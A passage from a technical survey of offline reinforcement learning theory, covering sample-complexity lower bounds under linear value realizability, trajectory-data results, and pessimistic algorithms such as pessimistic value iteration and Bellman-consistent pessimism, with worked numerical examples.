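| Reward at the last step | $+1$ or $-1$, with mean $r_0$ | $r_0\sqrt m$ |
| In the data | yes, uniformly | never |

Adding up the rewards shows that action 1 in any ordinary state has value $v=r_0m^{(H-h)/2}$, and that the special state at the same step has value $\sqrt m\,v$. A linear function must have this ratio, because the special feature vector is the sum of $m$ unit vectors divided by $\sqrt m$. Action 2 in each ordinary state has its own feature, so the weights can match its value under any policy.

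From the special state at the first step, every policy has value $r_0m^{H/2}$. With $d=20$, $H=10$ and $m=10$, this value is 0 if $r_0=0$ and 1 if $r_0=10^{-5}$. In the data, the two cases differ only in the final rewards, which are $+1$ with probability 50% in the first case and 50.0005% in the second. Telling them apart with probability 0.9 takes on the order of $m^H=10^{10}$ samples. The general lower bound is of order $(d/2)^H$.

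Under least squares, the small error grows quickly. Suppose the dataset has $N=10^6$ transitions for each step and the policy always takes action 1. At step 10, the regression estimates the value of the special state with a standard error of $\sqrt{d/N}=0.0045$. At step 9, action 1 leads from every ordinary state to the special state, so the labels for action 1 all equal this estimate and share its error. The fitted function then gives the special state at step 9 a value $\sqrt{10}\approx3.2$ times the label, which raises the error to 0.014. The error grows by the same factor at each earlier step and reaches 141 at step 1, although the true value is either 0 or 1.

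If $v$ is the estimated value of the next special state, an exact backup gives $v$ for action 1 in the ordinary states and $v$ plus the reward in the special state, so an error in $v$ carries over unchanged. But the data never contain the special state's reward, and a linear function that gives $v$ for action 1 in the ordinary states must give the special state the value $\sqrt m\,v$. This equals $v$ plus the reward only when $v$ is exactly right. The class therefore contains the true value functions but not the backups of slightly wrong ones, so Bellman completeness fails.

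Wang and colleagues also prove an upper bound for the same regression when $Q^\pi$ is linear. Let $C_h$ be the smallest number for which the feature covariance of the pairs that $\pi$ reaches at step $h$, one step after the data of step $h-1$, is at most $C_h$ times the covariance of the data at step $h$. The squared error is then at most a constant times

$$\Big(\prod_{h=1}^HC_h\Big)\,dH^5\sqrt{\frac{d\log(dH/\delta)}{N}}.$$

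If every $C_h$ is at most $1+1/H$, the product stays below $e\approx2.7$. In the example with $d=20$, $C_h$ is 11 at every step after the first. Without completeness, this method is therefore safe only when the data are close to what the policy would produce.

The lower bound also applies to finding a good policy. If the agent first chooses between a guaranteed reward of 0.5 and entering the hard problem, it must know whether the hard problem is worth 0 or 1 to choose well.

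### Unlimited data that do not help

In the example above, a large enough dataset eventually gives the right answer. *A Variant of the Wang-Foster-Kakade Lower Bound for the Discounted Setting* (Amortila, Jiang and Xie, 2020) shows that in a discounted problem even infinite data may not be enough.

The counterexample has two states, A and B, with one action each. State A leads to B without reward, and B leads to itself with reward $r$ at every step. The single feature equals $\gamma$ at A and 1 at B. The value is $\gamma r/(1-\gamma)$ at A and $r/(1-\gamma)$ at B, so the weight $\theta=r/(1-\gamma)$ represents both exactly. All the data come from A. The feature covariance is $\gamma^2$, or about 0.9 at $\gamma=0.95$, so the feature coverage is excellent by the standards of regression.

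But the dataset contains only copies of one transition, from A to B with reward 0, and says nothing about $r$. The linear equation that it gives is

$$(\gamma-\gamma\cdot1)\,\theta=0,$$

which holds for every $\theta$. For LSTDQ this means $A=0$, and fitted Q-evaluation returns whatever weight it started with. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.95$, the value of A can be anything from 0 to 19, and no estimate can guarantee an error below 9.5.

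A noiseless transition gives the learner the inner product of $\theta$ with $\phi(s,a)-\gamma\phi(s',\pi)$, and the second term can cancel the first. Data that cover all directions of $\phi$ may therefore leave some directions of this difference uncovered. This cannot happen with a fixed horizon, because the labels at the last step are pure rewards. Unlimited data therefore determine the last step's weights, then those of the step before, and so on. This backward procedure is unavailable in the discounted problem, which has no last step.

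The difficulty remains with $d$ copies of the problem and one feature for each, which give the covariance matrix $\gamma^2I/d$. Amortila, Jiang and Xie turn the example into a choice between actions by adding a second action at A that leads to another absorbing state with its own unknown reward. Each action's value can then be anything from 0 to 19, independently of the other, so no learner can reliably pick the better action.

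### Choosing the best dataset in advance

Both constructions have few states, so a learner could solve them with a dataset that covered every state. In *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, Zanette (2020) asks whether some good dataset always exists. An oracle that knows the learning algorithm and the full set of candidate problems chooses the state-action pairs in advance. The learner then sees the exact reward and transition probabilities at each pair, as if it had infinite data there.

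Each candidate problem has a hidden unit vector $w$ with no negative entries. In the starting state, the agent can take a safe action, which gives a reward of $1/2$ and ends the episode, or a vector action, which is any vector $a$ of length at most 1 with no negative entries. A vector action leads to an intermediate state with probability $\min(a^\top w/\gamma,1)$ and otherwise ends the episode. In the intermediate state, the agent can choose from the same vector actions again. Each $w$ has two versions of the problem, one where vector actions always give zero reward and one where they give $\max(a^\top w-\gamma,0)$.

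$Q^*$ is linear in both versions. In the version where vector actions can earn reward, repeating $a=w$ earns $1-\gamma$ at every step, so the intermediate state has value 1. An action with $a^\top w\le\gamma$ then has value $\gamma\cdot(a^\top w/\gamma)=a^\top w$. For the remaining actions, the reward $a^\top w-\gamma$ plus the discounted next value $\gamma$ is also $a^\top w$. In the other version, every vector action has value 0. The best first action is therefore $w$, with value 1, when vector actions can earn reward, and the safe action, with value $1/2$, when they cannot.

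The two versions differ only for actions with $a^\top w>\gamma$. At $\gamma=0.99$, these lie within about 8 degrees of $w$. To distinguish them, a dataset chosen without knowing $w$ must include, for every possible $w$, an action within that angle. By Zanette's bound, this takes more than $10^{13}$ state-action pairs at $\gamma=0.99$ with 22 features, and the number grows exponentially with the dimension.

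A learner that can choose each action after seeing earlier results solves the problem with $d+1$ actions, where $d$ is the number of entries in $w$. It tries the $d$ standard unit vectors, whose transition probabilities reveal the entries of $w$, then takes the action $w$ and checks whether it earns a reward. The difficulty comes from having to fix the dataset before seeing any results. However, interaction is not always enough when $Q^*$ is linear. As Wang, Wang and Kakade recall in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap*, Weisz and colleagues proved in 2020 that some such problems take exponentially many samples even with a simulator.

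Zanette proves a similar bound even when $Q^\pi$ is linear for every policy, if the oracle can choose any state-action pairs instead of choosing policies to run.

### Covering every reachable state

In all these constructions, some policy visits state-action pairs that the data lack, so the density ratio between policy and data is unbounded. Chen and Jiang conjectured in 2019 that realizability would not suffice even if the concentrability coefficient were bounded for every policy. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved the conjecture in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

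In their construction, the agent makes one real decision. A safe first action leads to a state that pays a known reward of $3\gamma/8$ at every step. A risky first action leads to one of a huge number of middle states, in which the actions have no effect. Only some middle states are reachable this way, and these lead either to a state X, which pays 1 forever, or to a state Y, which pays nothing. The unreachable middle states lead either to Y or to a state Z. The learner has to distinguish between two families of problems:

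| | Family 1 | Family 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of middle states that are reachable | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance that a reachable one leads to X | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance that an unreachable one leads to Z | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Reward per step in Z | 1/3 | 1 |
| Share of logged middle states followed by X | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Share of logged middle states followed by Z | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Better first action | safe | risky |

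The data include the middle states uniformly, including unreachable ones, as well as the start, the safe state, X and Y. They contain nothing from Z, which is allowed because no policy can reach it. The density ratio is at most 16 for every policy.

Within a family, all middle states have the same value, because the reward in Z exactly offsets the different probabilities. Two features, $f_1$ for the first family and $f_2$ for the second, are therefore enough to represent the value of every policy in every problem linearly, so $d=2$. On this data, every mixture $\theta_1f_1+\theta_2f_2$ whose weights add up to 1 satisfies the LSTDQ equations, so LSTDQ cannot distinguish the families even with unlimited data.

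Other algorithms could tell the families apart if the same middle state appeared several times in the data, but such repeats are rare when there are many states. Foster and colleagues prove that a learner with fewer than about $S^{1/3}/20$ samples, where $S$ is the number of states, loses at least $\gamma^2/(32(1-\gamma))$ on some problem. With $10^{15}$ states and $\gamma=0.99$, this lower bound is about 3 even with nearly 5,000 samples, while choosing the wrong action loses 12. An online learner could take the risky action a few dozen times and count how often it reaches X.

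The difficulty comes from the unreachable states in the data, an effect Foster and colleagues call over-coverage. If the data contained only reachable middle states, the share followed by X would be 1/4 or 1/2, which would be enough to settle the question. Completeness would remove the difficulty, but the class cannot be complete. In a problem from the second family, the backup of $f_1$ is three times as large at reachable middle states as at unreachable ones, so a complete class would need a separate function for every possible set of reachable states.

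A log rarely contains states that no policy can reach. Foster and colleagues therefore prove a second bound for data that are a mixture of distributions that policies produce. They replace Z with a chain of further layers of the same kind, so that policies reach Z only with a tiny probability. The required sample size is then at least of order

$$\min\Big\{\frac{S^{1/3}}{(\log S)^2},\ 2^{C/32},\ 2^{1/(1-\gamma)}\Big\},$$

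where $C\ge64$ bounds the density ratio. It is again impossible to learn efficiently in general, although the bound has force only when both $C$ and the effective horizon are large.

### States that the learner has to merge

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024) use state aggregation to explain these failures for the task of evaluating one policy. If every function in the class has the same values at two states, and each state appears in the data at most once, the learner cannot tell them apart and can only treat them as one state, whose transitions are the average over the data. They prove lower and upper bounds on the sample size in terms of the density ratio in this merged model, which they call the aggregated concentrability coefficient.

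In Foster and colleagues' example, merging the middle states gives a model in which the risky action leads to Z with probability 3/8. In the real process, the policy never reaches Z, but using the merged model requires data from Z, and the dataset has none.

The density ratio can be much larger in the merged model even when a single policy produced all the data. Jia and colleagues construct a problem with three states per step. The evaluated policy always takes action 1, which leads from state 1 to state 2, from state 2 to state 3, and from state 3 to itself, so the policy is in state 3 from the third step on. The logging policy takes action 1 with probability $1/H^2$ and action 2 otherwise. From state 1 or 2, action 2 leads to state 3 with probability 1/2 and otherwise leaves the state unchanged. The true density ratio is of order $H^3$, mainly because the data rarely contain action 1.

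Now suppose that the class cannot distinguish states 1 and 2. Most of the merged state's data come from state 1, where action 1 leads to state 2 and so back into the merged state. The merged model therefore predicts that the evaluated policy mostly stays there. With $H=20$, the model gives the evaluated policy at least a 2.6% probability of being in the merged state at the last step, compared with about one in a million for the logging policy. The merged ratio, and with it the sample size, grows exponentially with $H$.

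Whole trajectories would reveal the mistake in this example, because a learner could follow what happens after action 1 twice in a row. Jia and colleagues therefore replace each step with $K$ copies. Before the last copy, action 1 leaves the state unchanged, and action 2 draws a new state from that step's logging distribution. The logging policy picks each with equal probability. With $K=21$, the chance that it never picks action 2 before the last copy is about one in a million, so the state at the last copy almost never depends on earlier steps. A trajectory is then hardly more informative than separate transitions. The evaluated policy always takes action 1, so its value stays the same, and the density ratio at most doubles. Evaluating this policy to within a constant divided by $H$ takes a number of trajectories exponential in $H$, even though the class contains only two functions, one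 of which is correct.

### When whole trajectories are enough

This last result requires the class to represent only the evaluated policy's value function. In *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL*, Tkachuk, Weisz and Szepesvári (2024) assume instead that $Q^\pi$ is linear for every policy. They prove that polynomially many samples are then enough to find a good policy if the data consists of trajectories.

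Their proof uses a connection between this condition and linear MDPs, which they credit to Weisz and colleagues (2023). The connection follows from applying the earlier argument about two policies that differ only in one state $s'$ to Q-functions instead of backups. One step before $s'$, the two Q-functions differ by $P(s'\mid s,a)$ times the gap in value between the two actions at $s'$. This difference is linear in the features, and dividing it by the gap shows that the transition probability is linear too. If the choice of action matters in every state, the problem is therefore a linear MDP and the class is Bellman complete. The argument fails only at states where all actions have nearly the same value under every policy.

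Suppose that the learner skips every state in which the choice of action changes the value by at most $\alpha$, leaving the action there to the logging policy. The label for a pair $(s,a)$ is then the sum of the logged rewards up to the next state that the learner does not skip, plus the estimated value of that state. With these labels, linear regression works as well as it does under completeness. Skipping reduces the value by at most $H\alpha$. A smaller $\alpha$ makes the weights larger, but the sample size depends only logarithmically on their size.

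Computing these labels requires following a trajectory past the skipped states, which is impossible if the dataset contains only separate transitions. In Foster and colleagues' example, the action matters only in the first state. With full trajectories, the learner would skip all later states and use the whole logged return as the label, so it would only need to average the returns that followed the risky action.

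The learner does not know which states to skip, because that depends on the unknown value functions. Tkachuk and colleagues describe the possible skipping rules with about $4d\log\log d$ weight vectors per step. In effect, their algorithm runs fitted Q-iteration for many candidate rules, keeps those with reliable estimates, and picks the one with the highest estimated value at the start. This is safe because each remaining estimate is close to the value of a real policy, and one of them comes from the correct rule.

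A later paper by Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan (2026), *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL*, improves the rate and adds a result for evaluating a given policy, which also requires knowing the logging policy. With density ratios of at most $C$ for every policy and logarithms dropped, the results compare as follows:

| Result | Value functions in the class | Data | Samples |
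|---|---|---|---|
| Foster and colleagues | of every policy | separate transitions | at least order $S^{1/3}$ |
| Jia and colleagues, evaluation | of the evaluated policy | trajectories | at least exponential in $H$ |
| Tkachuk and colleagues (2024), good policy | of every policy, linear | trajectories | $C^4H^7d^4/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Tkachuk and colleagues (2026), good policy | of every policy, linear | trajectories | $C^3H^7d^3/\varepsilon^2$ |
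| Tkachuk and colleagues (2026), evaluation | of every policy, linear | trajectories, known logging policy | $C^5H^7d^3/\varepsilon^2$ |

The positive results thus need both whole trajectories and linear values for every policy. For finding a good policy, Tkachuk and colleagues cite a 2026 lower bound that applies when the function class is only required to contain $Q^*$. Whether trajectories are strictly necessary is less clear when the learner has separate transitions from every step of one logging policy. Tkachuk and colleagues think such data is probably insufficient, because the labels depend on several consecutive states, but they do not prove it.

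The rates are polynomial but very large. With $C=5$, $d=20$, $H=10$, rewards between 0 and 1 and a tolerated loss of 1, the improved formula for a good policy gives $10^{13}$ trajectories. The exponential lower bound of Wang and colleagues, $(d/2)^H$, is $10^{10}$ samples for the same $d$ and $H$. With two actions, importance sampling can evaluate a policy over ten steps to this accuracy with about 100,000 trajectories. At $H=20$, with the tolerance still a tenth of the largest value, the formula gives about $3\times10^{14}$ trajectories, while the lower bound is $10^{20}$ samples. The advantage of the polynomial rate therefore appears only at longer horizons.

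The 2024 theorem also requires the value functions to be within about $\varepsilon^2/(C^2H^5d^2)$ of linear, or $10^{-9}$ in this example, a limit that the paper imposes to simplify the statement. Neither paper gives an efficient way to run the algorithm, because the set of candidate rules it searches is not convex.

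## Learning from data that cover only some policies

The guarantees for fitted Q-iteration and for whole trajectories require data that cover every policy the learner might return. Logs from hospitals and factories rarely do, because staff avoid actions they expect to be bad. Pessimistic methods need the data to cover only one good policy. They compute a lower bound on the value of each option and choose the one with the highest bound.

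### Why the greedy choice fails

Suppose an agent chooses once among 101 actions, and rewards have Gaussian noise with variance 1. One action has mean reward 0.5 and the other 100 have mean 0. The data contain the good action 1,000 times and each of the others once. The estimate for the good action is accurate to about 0.03. The other 100 estimates are single draws of noise, and the largest of them is about 2.5 on average. The greedy choice is therefore almost certain to be an action with mean 0, and more data on the good action would not change that.

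Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this effect spurious correlation, because the learner's choice depends on the same noise that affects its estimates.

A confidence interval corrects for this. Let $N(a)$ be the number of samples of action $a$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every estimate $\hat R(a)$ is within

$$w(a)=\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(202/\delta)}{N(a)}}$$

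of the true mean $R(a)$. At $\delta=0.05$ this is 0.13 for the good action and 4.1 for the others. The lower bound $\hat R(a)-w(a)$ is then about 0.37 for the good action and usually around $-1.6$ for the best of the others, so the rule picks the good action. If $\hat a$ is the action with the highest lower bound, then for any other action $a$,

$$R(\hat a)\ge\hat R(\hat a)-w(\hat a)\ge\hat R(a)-w(a)\ge R(a)-2w(a).$$

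The loss relative to $a$ depends only on how accurately the data measure $a$, and relative to the good action it is at most 0.26. The corresponding bound for the greedy choice also contains $w(\hat a)$, which can be 4.1. The density ratio, which measures coverage, is 1.1 for the policy that takes the good action and 1,100 for a policy that takes one of the others.

If one of the rare actions had mean 2, its lower bound under this rule would typically be near $-2$, so the learner would not choose it. A pessimistic learner can match the best policy that the data cover, but it does not find a better one that is rare in the data.

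### Pessimistic value iteration

Jin and colleagues apply the same idea to episodes of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1. Given $n$ logged episodes, their algorithm starts with $\hat V_{H+1}=0$ and works backwards from the last step. With sums over the logged transitions at step $h$, it computes

$$\Lambda_h=I+\sum\phi\phi^\top,\qquad \hat w_h=\Lambda_h^{-1}\sum\phi\,\big(r+\hat V_{h+1}(s')\big),$$

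$$\hat Q_h(s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top\hat w_h-\beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi(s,a)},\qquad \hat V_h(s)=\max_a\hat Q_h(s,a).$$

It also clips $\hat Q_h$ to the range from 0 to $H-h+1$, and the final policy is greedy with respect to $\hat Q_h$. Without the penalty, the algorithm would be fitted Q-iteration with slight regularization. With one-hot features the penalty is $\beta/\sqrt{N(s,a)+1}$, so it shrinks as the number of visits grows, as in the bandit. With general features it is large for feature vectors in directions that are rare in the data. In the earlier example with doses between 0 and 10 and data at doses 4 and 6, the penalty is 3.6 times as large at dose 10 as at dose 6.

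The scale $\beta$ has to be large enough for the penalty to exceed the regression error at every state and action. In a linear MDP, $\beta=c\,dH\sqrt{\ln(2dHn/\delta)}$ achieves this with probability at least $1-\delta$ for some constant $c$. Then $\hat Q_h$ never exceeds the backup of $\hat V_{h+1}$, and it falls below that backup by at most twice the penalty. The first property implies that $\hat V_1$ does not overstate the value of the learned policy. Following the optimal policy and adding up the shortfalls gives

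$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le2\beta\sum_{h=1}^H\mathbb E_{\pi^*}\Big[\sqrt{\phi(s_h,a_h)^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi(s_h,a_h)}\Big].$$

The expectation is over the states and actions that the optimal policy visits, so poor data elsewhere do not increase it. If the data cover all the feature directions of the optimal policy in reasonable proportion, the loss is of order $d^{3/2}H^2/\sqrt n$, up to logarithms. With 20 features and 10 steps, reducing the loss to 1 takes about 80 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Jin and colleagues also prove a lower bound that matches their upper bound up to factors of $d$ and $H$.

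The algorithm needs only one regression per step. Most of the computation is the penalty for every action in every logged next state, which takes about $Hn|\mathcal A|d^2$ operations. With 100,000 episodes, 10 steps, 4 actions and 20 features, that is 1.6 billion operations, which take a few seconds on a laptop.

This simplicity requires the linear MDP assumption. The penalty contains a square root, so $\hat Q_h$ is not linear, and Bellman completeness does not guarantee that its backup is linear. The proof needs the backup of every function to be linear, which, as Jiang and Xie note, is true only in linear MDPs.

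The pointwise penalty also requires more coverage than policy evaluation does. In the dose example, after rescaling for the sample size, the square root in the bound is about 5.1 at 0 and 10, the doses the evaluated policy gives, but 1 at that policy's mean feature vector. An algorithm that measures uncertainty about the policy's total value, instead of at each state and action, could have a bound about five times smaller.

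### Bellman-consistent pessimism

Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, propose such an algorithm. For each candidate policy $\pi$, it keeps every function in the class that is consistent with the data, meaning that its corrected Bellman loss is at most a threshold $\epsilon_0$. The lowest value that any of these functions gives the policy at the start is the pessimistic estimate $J^-(\pi)$, and the algorithm returns the policy with the highest estimate. For a linear class,

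$$J^-(\pi)=\min_\theta\big\{\phi_0^\top\theta:\ (\hat A\theta-\hat b)^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}(\hat A\theta-\hat b)\le\epsilon_0\big\},$$

where $\phi_0$ is the mean feature vector at the first step under $\pi$, and $\hat A$, $\hat b$ and $\hat\Sigma$ are the sample averages that LSTDQ uses. The consistent weights form an ellipsoid around the LSTDQ solution $\hat\theta$. If $\hat A$ is invertible and no other limits apply to the weights, the minimum is

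$$J^-(\pi)=\phi_0^\top\hat\theta-\frac{\sqrt{\epsilon_0\,\hat C_\phi}}{1-\gamma},$$

with the feature-dynamics coverage $\hat C_\phi$ computed from the data. This is again an estimate minus a margin. Jiang and Xie point out that one could not simply subtract the error bound for policy evaluation, because its coverage factor depends on the unknown dynamics. Minimizing over the consistent functions gives a valid margin without knowing that factor.

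With $\epsilon_0$ of order $V_{\max}^2d/n$, up to logarithms, the weights of $Q^\pi$ satisfy the constraint with high probability, so $J^-(\pi)$ does not exceed $J(\pi)$. The argument for the bandit then shows that the loss relative to any candidate policy $\pi$ is at most $J(\pi)-J^-(\pi)$. Every function the algorithm keeps has a small Bellman error on the data, so the identity behind the policy-evaluation bounds gives

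$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\lesssim\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C\,d}{n}},$$

where $C$ is the mean-feature coverage of $\pi$ alone. Xie and colleagues state their linear theorem with the average of $\sqrt{\phi^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}\phi}$ under $\pi$, and Jiang and Xie show that the mean feature is enough. The bound has the same form as the one for evaluating a single policy, so the earlier estimate of a million transitions at $\gamma=0.9$ carries over. Compared with pessimistic value iteration, the required sample size is smaller by a factor of $d$ when there are few actions.

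If a single policy collected the data, that policy's coverage factor is at most 1, so the learned policy is at most slightly worse than it. This matters when deciding whether to replace the data-collecting policy if it is already in use.

The candidates are softmax policies, which choose actions with probability proportional to $\exp(\phi(s,a)^\top\theta)$. The function class must contain the backup of each of its functions under every candidate. This condition is weaker than a linear MDP but differs from completeness under the maximum. Jiang and Xie relax it to completeness for the comparison policy only, provided that $Q^\pi$ is linear for every other candidate. The proof relies on softmax policies changing smoothly with their weights, which ensures that a finite cover exists. Xie and colleagues first used greedy policies, found a mistake in the proof, and report that correcting it would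 have added a factor depending on the number of actions.

Computation is the main drawback. Finding $J^-(\pi)$ for one policy is easy, but no efficient method is known for maximizing it over all softmax policies. Xie and colleagues therefore also give a practical algorithm called pessimistic soft policy iteration (PSPI). Starting from uniformly random actions, each round finds

$$f_k=\arg\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\big(f(s_0,\pi_k)+\lambda\,\hat{\mathcal E}(f,\pi_k)\big),\qquad \pi_{k+1}(a\mid s)\propto\pi_k(a\mid s)\,e^{\eta f_k(s,a)},$$

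where $\hat{\mathcal E}$ is the corrected Bellman loss. At the start of each episode, the final policy picks one of the $\pi_k$ at random and follows it throughout. With linear features the minimization is a convex quadratic problem, and the policy in each round depends only on the sum of the earlier weight vectors.

PSPI's loss falls more slowly with the amount of data, as $n^{-1/3}$ for a linear class and $n^{-1/5}$ in general, so halving it takes 8 or 32 times as much data, compared with 4 times at the $1/\sqrt n$ rate. Jiang and Xie analyze a version that keeps the constraint $\hat{\mathcal E}\le\epsilon_0$ in each round, which restores the $1/\sqrt n$ rate for linear classes. The policy updates add a loss that falls as $\sqrt{\ln|\mathcal A|/K}$ over $K$ rounds. At $\gamma=0.9$ with four actions, reducing this added loss to a tenth of $V_{\max}$ takes on the order of 14,000 rounds. With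 100,000 transitions and 20 features, those rounds take only minutes to compute.

Neither algorithm's guarantee extends to deep networks. Pessimistic value iteration needs a reliable error bar at every state and action, but practitioners often compute one from the last layer's features, and the theorem does not hold for those features. PSPI needs a minimax optimization that is hard to tune. Many practical methods instead penalize the log-ratio between the learned policy's action probabilities and those in the data. Jiang and Xie consider this a weak safeguard, because a moderate log-ratio at each step still allows an enormous probability ratio over a whole trajectory.

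The same approach works with less informative data. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) studies logs that record only the total outcome of each trajectory. Its pessimistic algorithm has a loss of order $H^2\sqrt{C/n}$, where $C$ is the density ratio of the best policy, and the paper proves a matching lower bound. Recording only totals increases the loss by a factor of $H$.

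### Inherent Bellman error offline

Value iteration needs completeness under the maximum, while Bellman-consistent pessimism needs it for each candidate policy. Completeness under the maximum does not imply completeness for softmax policies. Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, show that it does imply completeness for greedy policies of linear functions, by a short argument about derivatives. Ignoring rewards, completeness means that for every $\theta$,

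$$\mathbb E_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'}\phi(s',a')^\top\theta\Big]=\phi(s,a)^\top g(\theta)$$

for some function $g$. The derivative of the maximum with respect to $\theta$ is the feature vector of the greedy action. Differentiating both sides therefore shows that the expected next feature vector under the greedy policy is a fixed matrix times $\phi(s,a)$, and so the backup of any linear function under that policy is linear.

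If the equation holds only up to an inherent Bellman error $\mathcal I$, this argument fails, because two functions can be close everywhere and still have very different derivatives. Golowich and Moitra restore it by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the weights before the policy picks the greedy action. Averaging over the noise smooths both sides, and their derivatives then differ by at most about $\mathcal I/\sigma$. But the noise also makes the policy worse by an amount proportional to $\sigma$. The best compromise is $\sigma\approx\sqrt{\mathcal I}$, and for every comparison policy $\pi$ they obtain

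$$\mathbb E\big[J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\big]\le C_\pi\cdot\mathrm{poly}(d,H)\Big(\sqrt{\mathcal I}+\frac1{\sqrt n}\Big),$$

where $C_\pi$ adds up the square roots of the mean-feature coverage over the steps. The algorithm is a modified PSPI and runs in polynomial time. Even for $\mathcal I=0$, this was the first guarantee for linear Bellman completeness with single-policy coverage.

With all-policy coverage or online access, the loss grows in proportion to the inherent Bellman error $\mathcal I$. Offline with single-policy coverage, it grows in proportion to $\sqrt{\mathcal I}$, so reducing the loss tenfold requires an inherent Bellman error a hundred times smaller. Golowich and Moitra prove that no algorithm can avoid this square-root dependence, even with two features, two steps and four actions.

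The argument starts from a state with two actions, whose features are $(1,\,1-\mathcal I/2)$ and $(-1,\,1+\mathcal I/2)$. The reward is linear in these features, and the data determine that the second weight is 1 but not whether the first is $+1$ or $-1$. A policy that picks an action uniformly at random earns 1 in either case. Judged by the known weight alone, the second action looks better than the random policy by only $\mathcal I/2$, but it earns almost nothing if the first weight is $+1$. In a nearly identical state, with the small differences reversed, the first action looks better but earns almost nothing if the first weight is $-1$.

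In such states, the learner should pick an action almost at random. The full construction adds a sequence of states in which the known difference between the actions grows from $\mathcal I$ to about $\sqrt{\mathcal I}$. In the last of these states, picking at random loses about $\sqrt{\mathcal I}$. But the learner cannot act very differently in neighbouring states, because with an inherent Bellman error of $\mathcal I$ the unknown transitions may lead to either one. It must therefore lose about $\sqrt{\mathcal I}$ somewhere. This proof compares the learner with a policy other than the optimal one, and it remains open whether competing only with the optimal policy would allow a loss proportional to $\mathcal I$.

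### Why completeness is not enough for general classes

The result of Golowich and Moitra relies on linearity. For general function classes, Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) prove in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* that learning can be impossible when the data cover only the optimal policy, even if the class contains $Q^*$ and is complete under the maximum.

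Their construction has three steps. In the first, the agent chooses between actions $u$ and $v$. One of them pays 1 with probability $1/2$ and leads to a random state in group A. The other pays 1 with probability $1/2+\Delta$ and leads to a random state in group B. The groups are large, equal in size and hidden from the learner. Each middle state has one action, pays nothing and leads to the final state $s_A$ or $s_B$ according to its group. There the agent chooses among three actions with these rewards:

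| Final state | Action $x$ | Action $y$ | Action $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_A$ | 1 | $-2$ | 0 |
| $s_B$ | 0 | $-2$ | 1 |

In half of the problems, $x$ and $y$ swap their rewards. The best final reward is 1 in both states, so every middle state has optimal value 1 whatever its group. The function class pairs each of two possible first-step functions with each of two possible final-step functions, giving four members. The backup of either final-step function is 1 at every middle state, and backing up this constant function gives the correct first-step function, so the class is complete.

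The data contain the first actions $u$ and $v$ equally often, all the middle states, and only the action $z$ in the final states. The optimal policy takes the first action that leads to group B and then takes $z$, so its density ratio is 2. The learner never sees $x$ or $y$, one of which gives a reward of $-2$, so its only safe final action is $z$. The reward for $z$ is 1 after group B and 0 after group A, so the learner has to find out which first action leads to group B.

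One clue is the difference of $\Delta$ in the first rewards, which takes about $1/\Delta^2$ samples to detect. The other would be to see the same middle state in a first-step transition and in a second-step transition, which takes about $\sqrt S$ samples with $S$ states. Until then the learner can only guess, and a wrong guess loses $1+\Delta$. To reach an expected loss of $\varepsilon$, the number of samples must be at least of order

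$$\frac1\varepsilon\min\Big\{\sqrt S,\ \frac1{\Delta^2}\Big\}.$$

With $\Delta=0.001$ and $10^{12}$ states, the minimum is a million, and both numbers can grow without limit. In simpler problems, confusing two actions whose values differ by $\Delta$ loses only $\Delta$. Here the difference is that small only if play afterwards is optimal, and the learner cannot learn optimal play after group A from the data. Whole trajectories do not remove the difficulty in general, because a longer version of the construction needs on the order of $\min\{2^H,\sqrt S,1/\Delta^2\}$ trajectories, up to factors of $H$ and $1/\varepsilon$.

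A linear class avoids this problem because completeness must also hold for mixtures of its functions. The average of the two final-step functions has a maximum of 0 in $s_A$ and 1 in $s_B$. Its backup therefore differs between groups A and B, so the features of a complete linear class would have to distinguish the groups.

### Decision complexity and estimation error

Liu and colleagues conclude that the learner faces two separate difficulties. The data leave a set of plausible optimal value functions, and the learner must choose a policy that does well whichever of them is right. A common rule takes the plausible function with the lowest starting value and acts greedily on it. Suppose one function gives two actions the values 1 and 0, and the other gives them 0.49 and 0.51. This rule selects the second function and therefore the second action, which loses 1 if the first function is right,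 whereas the first action would lose at most 0.02.

Their algorithm instead chooses a probability distribution $p$ over policies to protect against the worst plausible environment $M$. For any weight $\omega>0$,

$$J(\pi^*)-\mathbb E[J(\hat\pi)]\le\underbrace{\min_p\max_M\Big\{J_M(\pi_M)-\mathbb E_{\pi\sim p}J_M(\pi)-\omega D(M)\Big\}}_{\text{decision complexity}}+\underbrace{\omega D(M^*)}_{\text{estimation error}},$$

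where $\pi_M$ is the optimal policy in $M$ and $M^*$ is the true environment. $D(M)$ is the largest squared average Bellman error of any plausible function along the path of $\pi_M$. Completeness and single-policy coverage make $D(M^*)$ small, at most of order $H^3C\ln(|\mathcal F|/\delta)/n$. In the construction with four functions, $D(M)$ is at most about $\Delta^2$ in every environment, so the estimation is nearly perfect. But the decision complexity stays near $1/2$ unless $\omega$ is of order $1/\Delta^2$.

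Learning becomes possible again under conditions that limit the decision complexity. One is a value gap, where in every state the best action is better than the second best by at least $\Delta$ in terms of $Q^*$. The decision complexity is then at most $H^2/(2\omega\Delta^2)+\omega D(M^*)$. With the best choice of $\omega$, the loss is at most

$$\frac{2H}{\Delta}\sqrt{D(M^*)},$$

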